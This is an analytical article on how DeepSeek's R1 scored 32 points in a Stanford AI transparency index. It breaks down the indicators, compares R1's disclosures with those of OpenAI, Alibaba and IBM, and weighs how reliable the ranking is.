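DeepSeek scored zero on the 12 indicators for usage data and impact. Most companies do badly on these indicators, and Wan and colleagues found that none publishes detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. For DeepSeek, the team found a download count on Hugging Face, a list of the company's own products and a list of outside applications that work with its models. But the indicators require the number of queries per month and the top five products of each kind.

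The team judged DeepSeek's lists somewhat inconsistently. It rejected the list of DeepSeek's own products because it could not tell whether the list was complete, but accepted the list of distribution channels without raising that objection.

DeepSeek promises in its privacy policy to delete or anonymize personal data it no longer needs. However, it did not receive the index's point for data retention because it did not disclose how quickly deletions take effect in the model.

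DeepSeek's seven zeros for monitoring after release are partly due to missing procedures. Its website has a "report a vulnerability" button that leads to a security email address. The team cited this button for two indicators, on security incidents and on misuse, but both also require a company to state how quickly it responds, and when and whether it discloses the results. The entry on disclosing flaws in the model does not mention the button, which probably made no difference because that indicator also requires a description of what happens after a report. DeepSeek's feedback tools similarly fell short because it published no summary of what users report.

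One indicator covers legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. DeepSeek's terms forbid anyone to probe, scan or test its systems or network for vulnerabilities without permission. The team took this as a ban on vulnerability research and gave no point. A plain statement that researchers have no protection would have earned the point, and the ban comes close to that. But the zero is reasonable, because the ban concerns computer security and leaves open how DeepSeek would treat someone who tests whether R1 gives dangerous answers.

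This gap is less serious than it would be for a closed model because researchers can download R1's open weights and test the model themselves. This does not let them test the filter on DeepSeek's hosted service.

Wan and colleagues found no bug bounty and no sign that DeepSeek works with governments on testing R1 after release. They caution that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in other ways, which an index designed in the United States could miss.

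### The commitment in China

DeepSeek earned its one point for accountability by taking part in the China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework, a set of voluntary pledges by Chinese AI companies on matters such as safety testing, data security and transparency. As evidence, the team linked to a website of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. DeepSeek scored zero on the other two accountability indicators because the team found no information about an oversight body or whistleblower protection.

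The standard requires a company to list all its commitments to government bodies everywhere it offers its model. The Index team accepted DeepSeek's entry, although DeepSeek offers R1 far beyond China and the entry does not show that the commitment it lists is the company's only one.

Because of this point, DeepSeek scored in three downstream subdomains, not two as Wan and colleagues write. They refer to six downstream subdomains, but the index has seven, so they probably counted from their chart, which leaves out accountability.

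The first-person statement in this entry most likely comes from the feedback DeepSeek gave in August or September 2025 on its draft scores. It opens with "We also participated", which suggests it was part of a longer reply, and its argument against comparing companies by their pledges makes most sense as a reply to someone scoring them.

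## How DeepSeek compares with other companies, and how far the score can be trusted

DeepSeek is in the lower middle of a ranking that has three very high scores at the top:

| Place | Company and model | Score | Weights | First draft of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | Open | Company |
| 2 | Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | Closed | Company |
| 3 | AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Open | Company |
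| 4 | Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| 5 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| 6 | Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | Closed | Company |
| 7 | OpenAI, o3 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| 8 | DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | Open | Index team |
| 9 | Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | Open | Company |
| 10 | Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | Open | Index team |
| 11 | Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| 12 | Midjourney, V7 | 14 | Closed | Index team |
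| 12 | xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | Closed | Index team |

Wan and colleagues give Meta 28 points and Anthropic 43 in the same passage, but only the scores in this table produce the published average of 40.69.

DeepSeek is almost nine points below that average. The top three companies account for most of the distance, since the other ten average 29.6. By domain, DeepSeek's position varies a great deal:

| Domain | DeepSeek | Average | Median | DeepSeek's place |
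|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 11 | 9.2 | 6 | 4th |
| Model | 14 | 13.8 | 13 | 6th |
| Downstream | 7 | 17.8 | 18 | 13th |

The ranks in the last column are based on the published subdomain scores. DeepSeek's entire shortfall is in the downstream domain, where it ranks last, one point behind Alibaba and xAI. It arguably deserved two more points for downstream mitigations, which would have tied it with Midjourney.

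How bad 32 looks also depends on the comparison group. DeepSeek scores slightly below the average of 34.9 for the eight companies with closed models. Wan and colleagues also group companies by business model, and DeepSeek scores slightly above the average of 30.3 for the seven companies, itself included, that offer both a consumer app and an API. The four that sell mainly to businesses average 68. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it.

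The nine American companies average 43 and the two Chinese ones 29, but most of that gap is due to IBM and Writer. Without them, the American average is 31.4.

### OpenAI, Alibaba and IBM

The next table gives points in the 15 subdomains that Wan and colleagues chart for every company. It leaves out data processing, methods, other resources and accountability.

| Subdomain (maximum) | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Alibaba | IBM |
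|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Data properties (5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Compute (9) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Model access (4) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risks (5) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Model mitigations (5) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Release (8) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Impact (7) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
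| Post-deployment monitoring (7) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Model behavior policy (4) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Downstream mitigations (5) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Acceptable use policy (5) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

OpenAI scored only three points more than DeepSeek, but the two companies earned their points for almost entirely different disclosures. OpenAI published how it tests for risks, how well its mitigations work and how it handles problems after release. It did not publish o3's size, architecture or training hardware, all of which DeepSeek published for R1.

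DeepSeek and OpenAI received the same result on 53 indicators and different results on 47. Since OpenAI is three points ahead, it must have earned 25 of those 47 points and DeepSeek 22. Both companies earned the point on only ten indicators. If each company's points had been spread across the indicators at random, they would have shared about 11, so the similar totals are close to a coincidence. DeepSeek documents how R1 was built much better than OpenAI does for o3.

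Google gave the index team an unusually full explanation for withholding the kind of information that DeepSeek releases. It argued that disclosing its training compute, along with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. DeepSeek released much of this information for R1, so it evidently judged the risk differently or thought it worth taking. It came third on compute with 44 percent, behind IBM and Writer, which each scored 100 percent. No other company scored above 22 percent.

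DeepSeek's results match Alibaba's most closely, with the same result on 88 indicators, which ties for the highest agreement between any two companies. DeepSeek has nine points that Alibaba lacks: three for compute, two for data processing, and one each for risks, model mitigations, release and the model behavior policy. Alibaba has three that DeepSeek lacks, for its versioning protocol and the protections it offers outside developers and business customers.

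DeepSeek earned two points for data processing with a short policy statement that lists what its filters remove. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba earned none, although it described a system that labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety to improve how it filtered and mixed the data. It also described using one model to extract text from PDF-like documents and another to clean up the result. The team gave no points because Alibaba did not name the specific methods or explain how it processed ordinary text.

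The different treatment is arguably justified, because DeepSeek named the unwanted material, which makes the purpose of its filters clear, whereas Alibaba mostly explained how it labels text, not what it discards. But the standard for methods requires companies to disclose all of them, and DeepSeek didn't do that either. If the team had been as strict with DeepSeek as with Alibaba on both indicators, DeepSeek would have scored 30 and ranked behind Meta.

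IBM is the best evidence that a company can release a model's weights and also explain how it made the model. It earned all 34 upstream points and is the only company that named the sources of its licensed data. IBM must also have earned every point that DeepSeek earned, because their results differ on 63 indicators and their totals differ by 63 points.

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM's answer on data acquisition is a single sentence that names four methods: existing public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data. That earned IBM the point that DeepSeek missed with "plain web pages and e-books". OpenAI missed it too. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes an open-ended statement that the training data was diverse, "including" public information from the internet, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers.

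Wan and colleagues note that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the example answers. This makes them easy to score, and probably easier to read than a technical paper. Part of the gap between IBM and DeepSeek therefore exists because IBM filled in the form.

Cost figures from IBM and Writer give a rough idea of how much DeepSeek's published $5.87 million for R1 leaves out. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer reported a total of $7 million to $8 million, and Wan and colleagues put the final run at about 80 percent of that. If DeepSeek's figure were a fifth of its total, as at IBM, R1 would have cost about $29 million. At Writer's share, it would have cost about $7 million. With only two companies to compare and such different shares, nobody outside DeepSeek can say which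 estimate is closer.

IBM had commercial reasons to be open. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, a researcher sums up the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". DeepSeek gives its weights away and runs a consumer chatbot, so it may get fewer questions about how its models are made. IBM may also have had fewer valuable secrets to protect, because Granite has 8 billion parameters, a little over 1 percent of R1's 671 billion.

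### The effect of taking part

The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54.1 points, while the six whose reports the team compiled average 25.0. DeepSeek has the second-highest score of those six, after Anthropic, and scored higher than Meta, which wrote its own report.

Wan and colleagues think this gap has two causes. One is that taking part raises a company's score, because the company can disclose facts that it had never published or that outsiders would struggle to find. Few companies would publish an organization chart with headcounts unless someone asked for it. On 59 percent of upstream indicators, the only companies that earned the point were those that wrote their own reports, compared with 17 percent of model indicators and 22 percent of downstream ones.

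The other explanation is that more open companies are more willing to take part. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as model weights, a change log or terms of use. The team could have found this information without a company's help, so taking part should make little difference to these scores. Companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, averaging 4.6 points out of six, while the others averaged 3.5. DeepSeek scored four.

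That difference is 18 percent of the available points, while the difference on the whole index is 29 percent. This suggests that more than half of the gap comes from the kind of company that takes part, but the estimate is very rough because it uses only six indicators. A company can also satisfy one of them, on documentation for responsible use, by stating that it provides no such documentation, so taking part could have helped even there.

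Of the six companies that didn't submit their own reports, DeepSeek probably lost the fewest upstream points as a result, because it had already published so much. It earned 11 of the 21 upstream points the six received. Still, a report could have resolved several indicators that DeepSeek narrowly missed, with one sentence for each. DeepSeek must know roughly how many operations R1's training took, and whether the e-books in its training data came from a public dataset.

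DeepSeek could still comment on its draft scores, and its point for government commitments probably came from that feedback. Companies updated an average of 18.9 disclosures at this stage, and their replies account for almost all of the average gain of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points. DeepSeek and Google are nine points apart, which is a typical gain, so the effort a company put into its reply could easily move it several places in the middle of the table.

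### Points for saying no

Of DeepSeek's 68 zeros, 22 are on indicators where a statement that it does not do something would have been enough, going by the standards and model answers in Stanford CRFM's company report. This does not mean that DeepSeek gave up 22 easy points, because some of the statements would have been false:

| Could DeepSeek truthfully say no? | Indicators |
|---|---|
| No, its own documents contradict it (7) | Link between mitigations and risks, effect of mitigations, reproducible tests of mitigations, rules for model behavior, enforcement statistics, protection of its own products against attacks, protection for outside developers |
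| Doubtful (2) | Documentation for responsible use, regional differences in policy |
| Possibly (13) | Research credits, outside testing before release, contracts with risk evaluators, protection against model theft, risk thresholds, bug bounty, process for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers, work with governments after release, extra protection for business customers, detection of the model's output, oversight body, whistleblower policy |

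For the first three indicators in the top row, DeepSeek would have to say that it does not mitigate risks through post-training, even though it trained R1 to be harmless. For enforcement statistics, it would have to say that it does not enforce its usage policy, even though it warns of bans in its user agreement. The two doubtful cases concern its advice to developers on safety filters and its requirement that answers comply with local laws.

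The 13 statements in the bottom row don't conflict with anything in the company report, but only DeepSeek knows how many of them are true. If all 13 are true, DeepSeek could have scored 45 points and placed fifth without changing anything it does. Eight of the 13 are downstream, where its score would have risen from 7 to 15.

A company can meet six more indicators, including those on energy, carbon and water, by stating that it doesn't have the information. DeepSeek could credibly say this about the most popular outside products that use R1, since people who download the weights don't have to tell DeepSeek what they build.

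Wan and colleagues adopted the rule on missing information after talking to companies, because earlier editions had asked for figures that only another party had. A similar argument supports giving points for plain denials, since the index measures disclosure and a company that admits it has no whistleblower policy gives its employees and the public useful information.

The rule does not usually give a company credit for admitting that it is withholding information. Anthropic called information proprietary on 27 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged on 33 that it does not disclose the information publicly. It is sensible to treat such admissions differently from a statement that a safeguard does not exist, but this makes the total hard to interpret. Two companies with the same safeguards can end up more than ten points apart because only one states which ones it lacks. DeepSeek's low downstream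 score is therefore good evidence that it discloses little about its safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how many it has.

### How secure eighth place is

DeepSeek's rank depends on small margins, with Meta one point behind it and OpenAI three points ahead. Without its three most doubtful points, which it received for agent protocols, the roadmap and the system prompt, it would score 29 and rank ninth. A similar check of the other companies would probably change their scores too, so this shows roughly how uncertain the ranking is and doesn't correct it.

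The larger differences are much more reliable. No plausible rescoring would bring DeepSeek near AI21 Labs, let alone IBM, or reverse the difference between its upstream and downstream results.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some Chinese disclosures despite the extra searches, and that 13 companies are too few for detailed conclusions about countries. Missed disclosures and the index's American perspective matter most for DeepSeek's downstream score, because companies outside the United States lag most in that area.

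The two Stanford AI centers behind the index have partnerships with companies it scores, including Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues say these partnerships did not affect the results. Kevin Klyman, one of the team, joined Google in October 2025. The team had settled the scores by then, according to the paper, and a colleague independently reviewed his work. The company reports are a useful safeguard because anyone can use them to check the reason for each of DeepSeek's points.

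### R1's score and later models

The score of 32 describes what DeepSeek had disclosed about R1 by late 2025. It covers more than one version of R1, because the evidence for the points on distribution channels and numerical precision comes partly from pages about the May 2025 upgrade.

About 20 of the 32 points come from documents specific to V3 or R1, which give figures such as data size and training time. DeepSeek would have to earn these points again for any new model. The remaining dozen or so come from general policies and pages, such as the terms of use and the change log, and would carry over as long as DeepSeek maintains those policies and pages.

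Companies can quickly lose points of the first kind. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 after it released Llama 4 without a technical report. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Stricter standards and new indicators explain part of the decline, but companies such as AI21 Labs and Meta also published less than before.

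The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers who offer a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of their training data. The index team aligned its data indicators with the official template for that summary and expects scores to rise as a result. DeepSeek had not signed the law's voluntary code of practice when the index was published, but the duty to publish a summary applies whether or not a company signs. Penalties became possible on August 2, 2026. A proper summary could raise DeepSeek's score on some of its weakest indicators, including those on public datasets and web crawling, but it would not earn most of the 29 points DeepSeek is missing on downstream indicators.
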